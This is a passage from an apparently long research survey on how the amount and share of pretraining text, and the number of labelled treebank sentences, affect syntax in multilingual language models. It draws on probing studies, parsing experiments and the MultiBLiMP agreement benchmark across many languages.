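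A weakness of Fujinuma and colleagues' design is that every model trained for the same number of steps, so each added language took training time away from the others, including English, the language of the labelled sentences. They also added the languages in only one order, so the 31-point gain for Bulgarian comes from a single pair of models. *Double Trouble* (2026) describes stricter controls for models that learn English and one other language. One comparison gives an English-only model and a bilingual model the same 1,500 steps of English, and gives the bilingual model another 1,500 in its second language. Another comparison equalises the total number of steps. A further control trains the two models on separate English documents, so that shared pages cannot explain a similarity between them.

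### When the language already has some text

Bulgarian gained so much from Russian partly because the model's pretraining data contained no Bulgarian. Dhar and Bisazza (2021), in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Syntactic Transfer in Multilingual Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested what happens when pretraining includes some text in the target language. They trained LSTMs, an older kind of network, on 10 million tokens of Italian and 80 million of a related language. They repeated the Italian text so that the models trained on about as many sentences in each language.

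The test measured subject-verb agreement, as in "The boys, who were lost in the forest, were found". A model passed if it gave "were" a higher probability than "was". A second version replaced each content word with a random word of the same grammatical form, so the sentences stayed grammatical but models couldn't use meaning as a clue.

| Training text | Ordinary sentences | Nonsense sentences |
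|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens of Italian | 79.8% | 79.4% |
| The same, plus Spanish | 86.8% | 80.7% |
| The same, plus French | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| The same, plus French, with separate vocabularies | 85.7% | 77.6% |
| 80 million tokens of Italian | 86.6% | 79.4% |

On ordinary sentences, adding Spanish text helped as much as having eight times as much Italian text. Adding French text made the model worse, although agreement follows much the same rules in French and Italian. The harm came largely from words spelled alike in the two languages, because the model represented each such word with one vector for both languages. When the researchers gave each language its own vocabulary, French text helped on ordinary sentences.

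Almost none of the added text helped on the nonsense sentences, which are a purer test of grammar. Spanish added 1.3 points, and even the larger Italian collection added none. The gains on ordinary sentences may therefore reflect better knowledge of which words go together. Results for Russian were similarly mixed. Adding Ukrainian raised scores on ordinary sentences from 88.2% to 90.4% but barely changed them on nonsense ones.

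Dhar and Bisazza also trained linear classifiers to name dependency relations from the vectors of the French-Italian models. When tested on Italian, classifiers trained on Italian labels got about half of the relations right, while those trained on French labels got fewer than 9% right, worse than always choosing the most common relation. mBERT's vectors transfer far better, as Chi and colleagues showed, so these small word-based networks are a poor guide to how much syntax mBERT shares between languages. Still, the results show that related text is an unreliable substitute for text in the language itself, and that its effect can depend on incidental choices such as the vocabulary.

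### Raw text and small treebanks

Chau, Lin and Smith (2020), in *Parsing with Multilingual BERT, a Small Corpus, and a Small Treebank*, continued mBERT's pretraining separately on four language varieties and measured the effect on parsing. Vietnamese was well represented in mBERT's original text, so the researchers used only 5% of its Wikipedia to imitate a language with little text. Irish was also in the original text, but its Wikipedia is about a fortieth the size of the Vietnamese one. Maltese and Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, were absent, though the text included English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, from which Singlish draws.

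In one version of the experiment, they also filled 99 unused slots in mBERT's vocabulary with word pieces it lacked. This cut the number of Maltese words containing an unknown piece from 49,791 to 1,124, out of about a million.

| | Irish | Maltese | Singlish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added raw text (million tokens) | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Training trees | 858 | 1,123 | 2,465 | 1,400 |
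| Labelled words in those trees | 20,000 | 23,000 | 22,000 | 24,000 |
| LAS, frozen mBERT | 68.2 | 67.1 | 74.0 | 63.0 |
| with raw text | 73.0 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 64.7 |
| with raw text and new word pieces | 72.7 | 79.9 | 76.7 | 64.3 |
| LAS, fine-tuned mBERT | 72.7 | 76.7 | 78.2 | 66.1 |
| with raw text | 75.5 | 82.8 | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| with raw text and new word pieces | 76.2 | 83.5 | 79.9 | 67.3 |

In the frozen model, adding raw text and new word pieces removed 39% of the Maltese parser's errors. The largest reductions from any version of the method were 15% for Irish, 11% for Singlish and 5% for Vietnamese. The four treebanks contain nearly the same number of labelled words, so the amount of labelled data can't explain why Maltese gained so much more. Varieties with less text in mBERT's original pretraining gained more.

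Most of the Maltese gain came from the raw text, which added 11.5 points alone; the new word pieces added another 1.4. Bad word splitting was a possible reason for the low scores of languages absent from pretraining in the thirteen-treebank study. In Maltese, bad splitting does some harm, but much less than the lack of text. Chau and colleagues also tried training the new pieces at a faster rate, which made no consistent difference.

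Continued pretraining exposes mBERT to new text and also specialises a model of 104 languages towards one. Irish and Vietnamese help separate these effects because mBERT had already been trained on both. Their added text came from the same Wikipedias that Google had used to train mBERT, so most of it was probably not new, and their gains of 4.8 and 1.7 points suggest how much specialising contributes. Subtracting these from the gain for Maltese, which was absent from mBERT's training data, leaves roughly 7 to 10 points for having any Maltese text. This estimate is crude because it rests on one absent language and because specialising could well produce a larger gain for a language the model handles badly.

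A comparison with two older methods supports the same reading. The researchers trained ELMo, an LSTM language model, only on the raw text for each variety. In Maltese parsing, ELMo scored 74.3 after training on a million tokens, while frozen mBERT, which was pretrained on a hundred languages but not Maltese, scored 67.1. The two were level in Irish, and mBERT was six points ahead in Vietnamese. Even fastText vectors, which ignore context, beat frozen mBERT by a point in Maltese. But mBERT with the Maltese text added beat them all, so its pretraining on other languages helped once it had also been trained on some Maltese.

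Lauscher and colleagues' parser, which also used frozen mBERT, gained 8.6 points of UAS when its labelled sentences in the target language rose from 100 to 1,000. A million tokens of raw Maltese gave a larger gain than that tenfold increase in trees, while 5.6 million tokens of Vietnamese gave about a fifth as much. The comparison is loose because Lauscher and colleagues used a different measure and languages that were all in pretraining, and their parser had already been trained on English trees.

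Fine-tuning narrows the differences. For Maltese, it roughly halves the gain from raw text, from 11.5 points to 6.0, because a fine-tuned model can learn some of the missing Maltese from the treebank's sentences. Adding raw text and keeping the model frozen still worked better for Maltese than fine-tuning without raw text (78.5 versus 76.7), but fine-tuning without raw text worked better for Singlish and Vietnamese.

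Like Lauscher and colleagues' parser, these parsers are much stronger than linear probes. When the vectors are frozen, they also run a BiLSTM over a weighted mixture of mBERT's layers. Chau and colleagues used parsing scores on a few hundred separate labelled sentences to choose how long to continue pretraining, so the method uses more labelled data than the training trees. Neither the stronger parsers nor the extra labels would favour Maltese in particular.

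### How much text is enough

In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) studied the effect of the amount of pretraining text. They applied the structural probe to twelve English encoders that other researchers had trained on 1 million to 1 billion tokens, three for each amount of text. The last column gives the average LAS after fine-tuning the models as parsers.

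| Pretraining tokens | UUAS, three models | Average UUAS | LAS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 55.8, 55.8, 57.0 | 56.2 | 65.5 |
| 10 million | 60.1, 61.5, 62.0 | 61.2 | 79.9 |
| 100 million | 68.5, 69.4, 70.0 | 69.3 | 84.0 |
| 1 billion | 70.8, 72.9, 77.2 | 73.6 | 85.7 |

The recovered trees improved with every increase in pretraining text, and UUAS rose by an average of about 1.75 points per doubling. Limisiewicz and Mareček's probe gained 3.3 to 5 points for each doubling of its labelled sentences, up to 1,000. So below about 1,000 sentences, doubling the treebank seems to help a structural probe more than doubling the raw text, although raw text is usually far cheaper to double. The two studies used different languages and slightly different scores.

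Part of the gain in the first step, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, comes from using a larger model. The models pretrained on 1 million tokens had six layers and 45 million weights, while the others had 12 layers and 125 million weights. The fine-tuned parsers gained most in this step and very little in the last one.

The best and worst of the three models trained on a billion tokens differ by 6.5 points, although they were almost equally good at predicting words. The three models differed only in training settings and chance. Comparing one 100-million-token model with one billion-token model could therefore have shown a gain of anywhere from 0.7 to 8.8 points, depending on which two were picked. Comparisons between single models, such as mBERT and XLM-R, are open to the same error, so a gap of a few points between them is weak evidence about the effect of their pretraining text.

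Pérez-Mayos and colleagues also tested whether the models predicted grammatical continuations. For instance, a full stop should be less likely after "Because the students did not like the material" than after the same words without "Because". The billion-token models did best on three of the six groups of tests, but the models trained on 10 million and 100 million tokens did clearly better on the group that includes this example. One 100-million-token model also had a higher average across all six groups than any billion-token model.

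The kind of text matters as well as the amount. In *Learning from Child-Directed Speech in Two-Language Scenarios* (2026), models trained on speech addressed to children did better on an agreement test than models trained on Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia models were better at answering questions. English scores were also higher than French ones, even when the text was of the same size and type.

In a multilingual model, a language's share of the text could matter separately from its amount, because the languages share the model's limited capacity. Most of the evidence on this concerns abilities other than syntax. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports an experiment that kept the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added increasing amounts of English, up to a total of 225 billion tokens. The non-English share fell as low as 40%, but scores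 in those languages on general benchmarks did not necessarily fall. This suggests that amount matters more than share, at least when there is plenty of text.

In *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024) directly examined how pretraining share relates to grammar. They probed two Google models, mT5 and ByT5, for number, case, gender and tense in 17 languages, whose shares of the pretraining data ranged from 0.57% for Basque to 5.67% for English. Each probe had 2,000 labelled examples. Both models were pretrained on the same text, but mT5 reads it as word pieces and ByT5 as single bytes. Their average accuracy was almost identical, at 82.6% for mT5 and 82.9% for ByT5.

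A larger share of the pretraining data went with higher accuracy in a regression that also included how irregular a language's word forms are. For a language of average irregularity, an increase of one standard deviation in share multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about eight. The effect was larger for irregular languages, and Dang and colleagues conclude that these benefit most from a larger share.

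The published scores are weaker evidence for this than the regression. Across the 17 languages, the rank correlation between a language's share of the pretraining data and its average accuracy is only 0.06 for mT5 and 0.05 for ByT5. Basque has the smallest share and one of the better scores, at 91.7% in mT5, while Russian has the second-largest share and the worst score, at 61.3%.

Some of the individual results also look like errors. mT5's probe scored 8.5% on Russian gender, which has three values, and 13.0% on Hindi case, which has two here. Both scores are far below chance, which suggests swapped labels or a similar fault, as with Rahbar's Hindi agreement probe. Grammatical number avoids most of these problems, because the researchers tested it in 16 of the 17 languages and no score fell below 68%. For number alone, the correlation with share rises to 0.55 for mT5 and about 0.4 for ByT5.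 Share may well have a moderate effect that is hard to see in averages over different sets of features.

Blevins and colleagues set the amount of pretraining text beside the amount of labelled data for syntax itself. They trained linear probes on their copy of XLM-R in 44 languages, all of them in its pretraining text, and calculated how closely each language's best score followed the two amounts:

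| Task | Correlation with pretraining text | Correlation with labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Whether two words are linked | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Naming the relation between two words | 0.41 | 0.53 |

With 44 languages, a correlation must reach about 0.30 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation for labelled data reaches this level on two tasks, and the correlation for pretraining text on one. On a test of sentence understanding, where all 15 languages had the same labelled sentences in translation, the correlation for pretraining text was 0.77. This agrees with Lauscher and colleagues' suggestion that a model needs more text to learn meaning than to learn structure.

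For languages already in pretraining, syntax scores rose with the number of labelled trees at least as closely as with the amount of pretraining text. The differences between the two columns are too small to rank the two factors, and the figures in each column don't control for the other factor.

### When syntax appears during pretraining

Researchers can also vary the amount of text by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Later checkpoints have trained for longer on the same languages in the same proportions. Blevins and colleagues saved 39 checkpoints over 1.5 million training steps and trained new probes on each.

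By step 20,000, just over 1% of the way through pretraining, the probes identified links between words with at least 98% of their best accuracy in every language. Naming the relations took somewhat longer, and most languages reached 98% of their best score in sentence understanding only after 100,000 steps.

The 98% threshold makes the early checkpoints look a little better than they are. The best accuracies for finding links ranged from 88.3% to 96.5%. If a language's best accuracy is 95%, a checkpoint that reaches 98% of it has an accuracy of 93.1% and makes 38% more errors than the best checkpoint. The researchers also give no random-weights baseline for this task, so part of the early success may come from the labelled data and the position of the words.

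Transfer between languages came later. A probe trained on one language and tested on another reached 98% of its best accuracy at finding links between words after an average of 115,000 pretraining steps, and at naming the relations after 209,000. XLM-R apparently learned to represent each language's syntax before it learned to represent syntax similarly across languages.

In many languages the final checkpoint did worse than an earlier one, even though the model kept improving at predicting text in every language. Much of the information had moved to lower layers. In the four languages where the researchers checked every layer for relation names, the best layer beat the last one by an average of 7.6 points.

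XLM-R's low frozen scores in the thirteen-treebank study were measured at its last layer. If that layer had lost syntax that lower layers kept, the scores would be weak evidence of the value of XLM-R's extra text.

Matsuda and Asahara (2026), in *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining*, used published checkpoints to test OLMo-2-7B, a left-to-right model, in 33 languages over the course of its training. Its pretraining text was almost entirely English, yet its final LAS was above 80 in 29 of the languages.

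Their method is closer to fine-tuning than to a linear probe. It leaves the model's own weights alone but adds small trainable matrices beside them, a technique called LoRA. The model then learns to write out a parse as a table, with a part of speech, a head and a relation for each word. Matsuda and Asahara compared the finished OLMo-2 with three multilingual models of similar size, all released in 2024:

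| LAS | OLMo-2-7B | gemma-2-9b | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.4 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| French | 92.8 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Czech | 92.1 | 94.5 | 94.2 | 94.1 |
| Japanese | 91.5 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| Lithuanian | 64.9 | 84.9 | 81.0 | 76.6 |
| Average of all 33 languages | 86.4 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 89.5 |

OLMo-2 trailed gemma by 4.7 points on average but by only 1.1 in English, so perhaps three or four points of the average gap come from OLMo-2's lack of pretraining text in other languages. That lack lowered scores only slightly in French, Czech and Japanese, where the labelled trees evidently made up for most of what the model was missing. Each treebank had more than 40,000 training words, and the researchers repeated the smaller ones so that every language got 300,000 to 600,000 words of training, counting repeats.

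This does not always work. In Lithuanian, OLMo-2 scored 20 points below gemma on the same trees. The Lithuanian treebank is one of the smallest, with 47,641 training words, but the Greek one is smaller still, and OLMo-2 scored above 80 in Greek. OLMo-2 also scored below 80 in Irish, Chinese and Turkish, whose treebanks each have about 100,000 training words, more than those of several languages that did well. Treebank size therefore doesn't explain which languages scored below 80.

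The "almost entirely English" training data may still have included a good deal of text in other languages. The developers kept only web documents that their software rated as at least 99% likely to be English, but the model trained on 3.9 trillion tokens. If one token in a thousand was in another language, that would be 3.9 billion tokens, several times the largest amount in the English experiments above. French and Czech probably have much more of this stray text than Lithuanian. The result shows that a model can do without deliberate inclusion of a language, but it is weaker evidence that a model can do without any text in that language.

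The checkpoints show that within the first 1,000 to 2,000 steps (4 to 8 billion tokens), the model had learned enough to form over 90% of the table's rows correctly in all 33 languages. Scores in other languages stayed below those in English throughout. The model learned indirect objects and clauses used as subjects late, and its performance on them remained unstable in many languages. This may be partly because some treebanks have hardly any labelled examples of them. The Lithuanian training set contains two indirect objects and the test set none.

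### Whether any experiment varied both

None of these experiments changed the pretraining text and the number of trees together within one language.

| Study | What varied in pretraining | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Fujinuma and colleagues | which languages the text included | the same English sentences throughout |
| Dhar and Bisazza | an added related language | none for agreement; fixed treebanks for the classifiers |
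| Chau and colleagues | added raw text in the test language | one fixed treebank per variety |
| Pérez-Mayos and colleagues | amount of English text | fixed |
| Dang and colleagues | nothing, but shares differ between languages | 2,000 examples per feature |
| Blevins and colleagues | time spent in pretraining | differs between languages, fixed within each |
| Matsuda and Asahara | time spent in pretraining | similar training volume for every language |

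Chau and colleagues came closest to this comparison, since they measured the effect of adding raw text for an absent language with a known, small number of trees. They measured the gain for Maltese with 1,123 trees, and nobody has measured whether it would be larger with 100 or smaller with 10,000. The OLMo-2 results hint that the gain would shrink with more trees, because a language's absence from pretraining usually lowered scores by only a few points when there were more labelled words and the model was far larger. But OLMo-2 differs from mBERT in too many ways for this evidence to be conclusive.

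Part of the missing experiment would take little effort, because Chau and colleagues published their code and data. Another group could add the Maltese text to mBERT once, then train parsers on 100, 300 and 1,123 trees with and without the added text. Testing more than 1,123 trees would require either new Maltese trees or another language that is absent from mBERT's pretraining but has a larger treebank, such as Ancient Greek.

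## Agreement in 101 languages, tested without a probe

Most of the experiments above needed labelled sentences to train a probe or a parser. A minimal-pair test, like the one Dhar and Bisazza used for Italian, needs no such training. It checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to "The boys walk" than to "The boys walks". Differences between languages therefore cannot come from the number of trees used to train a probe.

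A left-to-right model gives a sentence a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the words before it:

P(s) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The factors for "The" and "boys" are the same in both sentences, so the result depends only on the verb and any words after it. Chance accuracy is 50%.

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) built such pairs for 101 languages and tested 42 models on them. Rahbar instead used some of these pairs to train agreement probes.

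### How the pairs are made

The pairs test whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject in number, person or gender. A program makes them in four steps:

1. It searches the Universal Dependencies treebanks for sentences in which a verb has a suitable subject.
2. It checks that the language really requires agreement in such sentences.
3. It replaces the verb with a form that does not agree, using the treebanks' own labels and UniMorph, a database of inflected word forms.
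4. It keeps at most 100 pairs for each kind of agreement, choosing them to vary in vocabulary and difficulty.

The second step matters because agreement is optional in some languages. In the Turkish treebanks, only 16% of verbs that follow a plural subject are plural, so the Turkish counterpart of "The boys walks" is acceptable. In Dutch, the figure is 99%. The program drops a pattern if verbs in the treebank agree less than 90% of the time, but keeps it if there are too few examples to tell. In 14 of the 101 languages, the treebanks did not clearly confirm any pattern.

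The result is 128,321 pairs, though a later study by one of the same researchers reports 121,305. Gujarati has seven, while several languages, including Czech and Old Russian, have more than 4,000.

Most developers do not disclose their pretraining data, so Jumelet and colleagues used each language's token count in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a substitute. These counts rank languages reasonably well, but they do not show how much of a language's text a particular developer kept or how often the model trained on it.

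### Accuracy and the amount of web text

Gemma3-27B, one of the two best large models in the study, chose the grammatical sentence 78.3% of the time in the least common 60% of languages, 96.3% in the next 30%, and 98.0% in the most common 10%. These scores are for the base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as a chatbot.

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) repeated the test on newer models and divided the languages into four tiers by number of tokens. The table gives the average accuracy of the largest base model from each of six families, and the accuracy of the best of these models, Gemma 4 31B.

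| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Average of six models | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 97.8% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Under 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 68.6% |

Within each family, models scored about 5 to 6 points higher on a language with ten times as much web text. Newer models have hardly narrowed the gap. Gemma 4 31B, released in 2026, scores less than two points higher than Gemma 3 27B in the lowest tier.

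Probe training data can't explain any of this gap, but the gap is still only a correlation. The lowest tier includes dead languages such as Gothic and Hittite, and many of its languages have no close relative with much text. Its test pairs are also less reliable, as explained below.

The tiers also support the earlier suggestion that stray Ancient Greek text in web pages helped XLM-R do much better than mBERT on the language after fine-tuning. Ancient Greek is in the third tier, which means web pages contain at least 10 million tokens that software identifies as Ancient Greek.

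### Two models with different languages

Comparing two models on the same pairs gives better evidence about presence in pretraining, because the difficulty of each language stays the same. Jumelet and colleagues compared Llama3-8B with EuroLLM-9B, a model of similar size that was pretrained on 35 mostly European languages. EuroLLM was significantly better in 19 of the 32 tested languages that they count as part of its pretraining. Llama was significantly better in 31 of the 101 languages, and it did better overall in the languages that EuroLLM's developers had left out.

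The size of the effect is easiest to see among the 38 languages with 1 to 100 billion tokens in Common Crawl. EuroLLM's developers included 22 of them, counting Serbo-Croatian because Croatian is on their list. Averaging the published scores gives:

| Languages | Llama3-8B | EuroLLM-9B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 in EuroLLM's pretraining | 92.8% | 96.7% | +4.0 |
| 16 not in EuroLLM's pretraining | 91.3% | 79.1% | −12.3 |

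Llama does about equally well on the languages EuroLLM's developers included and on the rest, so the two groups seem similarly hard. EuroLLM is 4 points ahead of Llama on the included languages and 12 points behind on the others, which puts the benefit of inclusion at about 16 points. For example, EuroLLM scores 96.6% in Latvian, which its developers included, against Llama's 82.5%, but only 67.8% in Icelandic, which they did not include, against Llama's 85.3%.

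This estimate has weaknesses. The 16 languages include Hebrew, Georgian, Marathi and others that are far from most of EuroLLM's languages, so a lack of relatives may add to the gap. The models also differ in more than their lists of languages, and nobody outside Meta knows how much text in each language Llama was trained on. But the gap does not depend on labelled training data, unlike the results of the thirteen-treebank study.

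### Small models trained on one language

Jumelet and colleagues also tested the Goldfish models, each of which learned from text in a single language. *Goldfish* (2024), by Chang, Arnett and colleagues, describes the full collection, which covers 350 languages. Jumelet and colleagues used the models trained on 1 GB of text, or on whatever was available if there was less. They give the models' size as 500 million parameters in the body of their paper and 125 million in the results table. The smaller figure is probably right, but even if the larger one is, Llama3-8B is 16 times as big.

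Goldfish models exist for 70 of the 101 languages. They significantly outperformed Llama3-8B in 39 of these and did significantly worse in only seven. Their average over the 70 languages was 93.8%, compared with 89.4% for Llama3-8B, 92.6% for Llama3-70B and 93.2% for Gemma3-27B. So the average advantage over the largest models is small, but in some languages it is huge:

| Language | Tokens in Common Crawl | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | Gemma3-27B | Goldfish |
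|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 100 billion | 99.4 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 96.4 |
| Bulgarian | 1 to 100 billion | 93.6 | 96.0 | 99.2 | 97.2 |
| Catalan | 1 to 100 billion | 94.8 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| Icelandic | 1 to 100 billion | 85.3 | 91.0 | 96.0 | 98.4 |
| Northern Sami | 10 million to 1 billion | 68.2 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 96.9 |
| Wolof | under 10 million | 85.0 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 97.0 |
| Veps | under 10 million | 69.5 | 70.6 | 62.0 | 59.4 |

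A small model gets Northern Sami agreement right 97% of the time, so this agreement isn't too hard to learn from a modest amount of text. The large models' low scores must have some other cause.

A regression on individual sentence pairs supports this. It predicted how strongly a model preferred the grammatical sentence, using the language's frequency in Common Crawl and features such as sentence length and the distance between subject and verb. Higher frequency was associated with a stronger preference in Llama3-70B and Gemma3-27B, but not in the Goldfish models, which were trained on roughly equal amounts of text across languages. If common languages had easier sentences, frequency should have predicted a stronger preference in the Goldfish models too.

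However, the regression provides little evidence about the smallest languages. By Chen and Jumelet's count, the lowest tier supplies only 12% of all pairs, and many of its languages have no Goldfish model.

### Share, amount or quality

Jumelet and colleagues suggest that a model learns a language's grammar less well when that language makes up only a tiny part of the training mix. The Common Crawl counts come from a sample of 3.9 trillion tokens, so a language with a billion tokens makes up about 0.026% of it, whereas a Goldfish model is trained on that language alone.

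But a language with a tiny share usually has little text overall, and the amount of text matters too. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) compared Goldfish models trained on 100 MB and 1 GB of text in the same language. Its sentence pairs test words like "ever" and "anymore", which normally need a negative or a question ("She does not drink milk anymore", but not "She drinks milk anymore"). The tenfold increase in text raised accuracy from 66.6% to 86.6% in Dutch, from 74.5% to 92.4% in Czech and from 92.4% to 96.9% in Bulgarian, but made no difference in Danish. Each language made up 100% of its models' training data at both sizes, so share cannot explain these gains.

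The amount of pretraining data does not fully explain the results either. The Goldfish model was significantly better than every other model in 14 languages, and five of these (Albanian, Catalan, Galician, Icelandic and Marathi) have more than a billion tokens in Common Crawl. Goldfish's 1 GB of training text is about 170 million tokens, at about six bytes per token. Unless the developers of the large models discarded most of the available Catalan, those models were trained on more Catalan than Goldfish was, and they still scored slightly lower.

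The likely problem for languages like these is that they compete with others for capacity in the model. Moving from Llama3-8B to Llama3-70B, which has more capacity, cuts the average gap to Goldfish from 4.4 points to 1.2. Dividing one vocabulary among many languages may also hurt performance. Jumelet and colleagues found that all the models they analysed, including Goldfish, did worse when the correct verb form was split into more word pieces than the wrong one.

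Increasing model size barely helps in Northern Sami and Wolof, where the larger Llama scores only 3.5 and 1.1 points higher than the smaller one. The Llamas probably had too little usable text in these languages. Filtering may have removed some of it, and some pages labelled as Wolof may not be Wolof. Goldfish may also have had cleaner text. In Veps, however, the Goldfish model does worse than both Llamas, most likely because there is so little Veps text that a model gains more from related languages such as Finnish and Estonian.

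The controlled experiment on data mixtures described earlier also suggested that the amount of text in a language matters more than its share of the mixture, but it used languages with plenty of text and did not test grammar. Separating the explanations for small languages would require training one multilingual model on exactly the texts that the Goldfish models used.

### What chatbot training changes

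Developers usually train a model further after pretraining to follow instructions and give answers people like. This post-training uses mostly text in a few large languages. Jumelet and colleagues estimate that it lowers accuracy on their pairs by 3.3 points on average.

The researchers also asked whether post-training in a language can replace pretraining in it. Aya-8B was post-trained in 23 languages, and it significantly outperformed the chat version of Llama3-8B in eight of the 18 that were tested (44%). EuroLLM outperformed the base version of Llama3-8B in 59% of its languages. The researchers conclude that adding a language to pretraining helps more. That is plausible, but the two percentages come from too few languages to differ significantly. Aya's languages are also larger on average than EuroLLM's, so there was less room to improve on Llama.

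Chen and Jumelet compared base and post-trained versions of the same models. They argue that languages with little text lose the most accuracy after post-training, but this depends on how one measures the drop. The last column below, calculated from their published averages, shows the share of accuracy above the 50% chance level that is lost.

| Tokens in Common Crawl | Base | Post-trained | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
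|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% |
| Under 10 million | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% |

The lowest tier loses the fewest percentage points because it started with the lowest accuracy. Comparing individual pairs supports the researchers' claim better. Among pairs that the base model got right by the same margin, the post-trained model's odds of error were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the lowest tier than in the highest.

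Agreement gets worse after post-training even in English. For example, the base version of Gemma 4 31B assigns a higher probability to "Many details remain to be worked out" than to the version with "remains", while the post-trained model does the reverse. Some of the measured loss may come from formatting rather than lost grammar, because Chen and Jumelet wrapped the sentences in each chat model's usual conversation format but gave them to base models as plain text. The loss also varies between model families, from 1.4% of above-chance accuracy in the small multilingual model TinyAya to 30.9% in Gemma 4 31B.

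Putting a short sentence before each pair to name its language recovers some of the accuracy. The German sentence was "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch" ("This is a sentence in German"). In post-trained models, a cue written in the tested language raised accuracy by 2.1 points in the lowest tier, or by 2.8 points excluding languages, such as Gothic, for which the researchers could not translate the full sentence.

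Chen and Jumelet's averages imply a gain of about 1.9 points for the 45 languages in the top two tiers, though they describe the gain as close to zero in languages with a lot of text. An English cue worked nearly as well as a native one. Averaged over all languages and the six largest post-trained models, accuracy was 78.3% with no cue, 80.1% with an English cue and 80.6% with a native one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the model which language to expect.

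Asking a model which sentence is correct is a much worse test than comparing the probabilities it assigns to the sentences. The base version of Llama 3 8B scored 54.5% on the first test, barely better than guessing, and 80.9% on the second. The probabilities of base models are the best evidence of what a model learned from pretraining text.

### The limits of agreement pairs

Agreement is a small part of syntax, and some languages don't have it. MultiBLiMP leaves out Chinese and Vietnamese, both in the thirteen-treebank study, because their verbs do not change to match the subject. Most of the languages it includes are Indo-European.

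A high score on these pairs also doesn't guarantee that a model handles harder constructions in the same language. *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Kryvosheieva and Levy, 2024) tested 18 models, including mBERT and XLM-R, on Basque, Hindi and Swahili sentences that a program built from templates and hand-made word lists. Native speakers checked only five of the 1,000 pairs in each set. The models averaged 87% in Hindi, 74% in Basque and 50% in Swahili.

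Swahili, which MultiBLiMP doesn't cover, sorts its nouns into many classes, and verbs and adjectives have to match the class of their noun. In "The houses of these old scientists are red", the word for "red" must match "houses", but mBERT and XLM-R were as likely to match it to "scientists". Both models had trained on Swahili text, so a language's presence in pretraining is not enough for a model to learn its agreement rules.

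Basque verbs agree with their objects as well as their subjects, and many errors occurred in sentences with an indirect object. Indirect objects are about eight times rarer than subjects in the Basque treebank. MultiBLiMP tests only subject agreement, and Llama3-8B scores 94% on it in Basque.

In the smallest languages, low scores may be due to the test rather than the models. Warlpiri has only 12 pairs, so a model that guesses could easily score from 25% to 75%. Nearly all the models get at most one of the nine Tupinambá pairs right, which is too consistent for guessing. Either the sentences marked as wrong are grammatical, or some superficial feature, such as the number of word pieces, favours the wrong form. When Chen and Jumelet kept only the 12 lowest-tier languages with the most pairs, Gemma 3 27B's average rose from 66.7% to 72.0%.

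Speakers have not checked the pairs in most of the 101 languages. Güven and colleagues had speakers check pairs in 17 languages from a separate collection they had built semi-automatically, and had to correct or discard some. Reviewers flagged 9.6% of the pairs they judged overall and 30% of those in English, though two thirds of each sample were pairs on which models had given extreme results.

All the grammatical sentences come from published treebanks, so some may have been in a model's pretraining data, and the model may have assigned them higher probability for that reason. This could inflate the Goldfish model's accuracy in Welsh, for example, since most of the Welsh treebank comes from Wikipedia. Requiring a treebank also excludes most of the world's languages, including nearly all of those with the least text, where average accuracy would probably be lower still.

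### Combining probes with minimal pairs

As noted earlier, Agarwal and colleagues found almost no relation between probe scores and accuracy on minimal pairs among 32 models in English, which suggests that the two tests do not measure the same knowledge. A shortage of labelled trees cannot explain this, because they trained their probes on nearly 40,000 sentences.

Scores from two other probes, Limisiewicz and Mareček's version of the structural probe and one that predicts each word's head directly, also failed to predict overall accuracy. On subject-verb agreement, models with better structural-probe scores did slightly worse, though not significantly.

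Probe results were significantly related to the models' accuracy in only one of 13 areas of grammar, the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to. Even that may be a coincidence, because a control probe that had learned only how similar words are in meaning predicted the models' accuracy on irregular verb forms, and there was no reason to expect this.

Within each model, Agarwal and colleagues compared the trees of sentences from pairs the model got right with those from pairs it got wrong. Correctly judged pairs had better trees in at least five of the 32 models for only eight of the 67 types of sentence pair.

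A probe score therefore can't replace a test of behaviour, which is another reason not to rank mBERT above XLM-R on probe scores alone. But Agarwal and colleagues compared models within one language, English. The effect of pretraining text shows up in comparisons between languages, which differ far more than the English models do. Probe scores could still separate Bulgarian from K'iche' even if they fail to rank the 32 models.

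Ten of the languages in the thirteen-treebank study also appear in MultiBLiMP, which allows a rough check. The table lists mBERT's error reductions beside Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on agreement, as reported by Chen and Jumelet.

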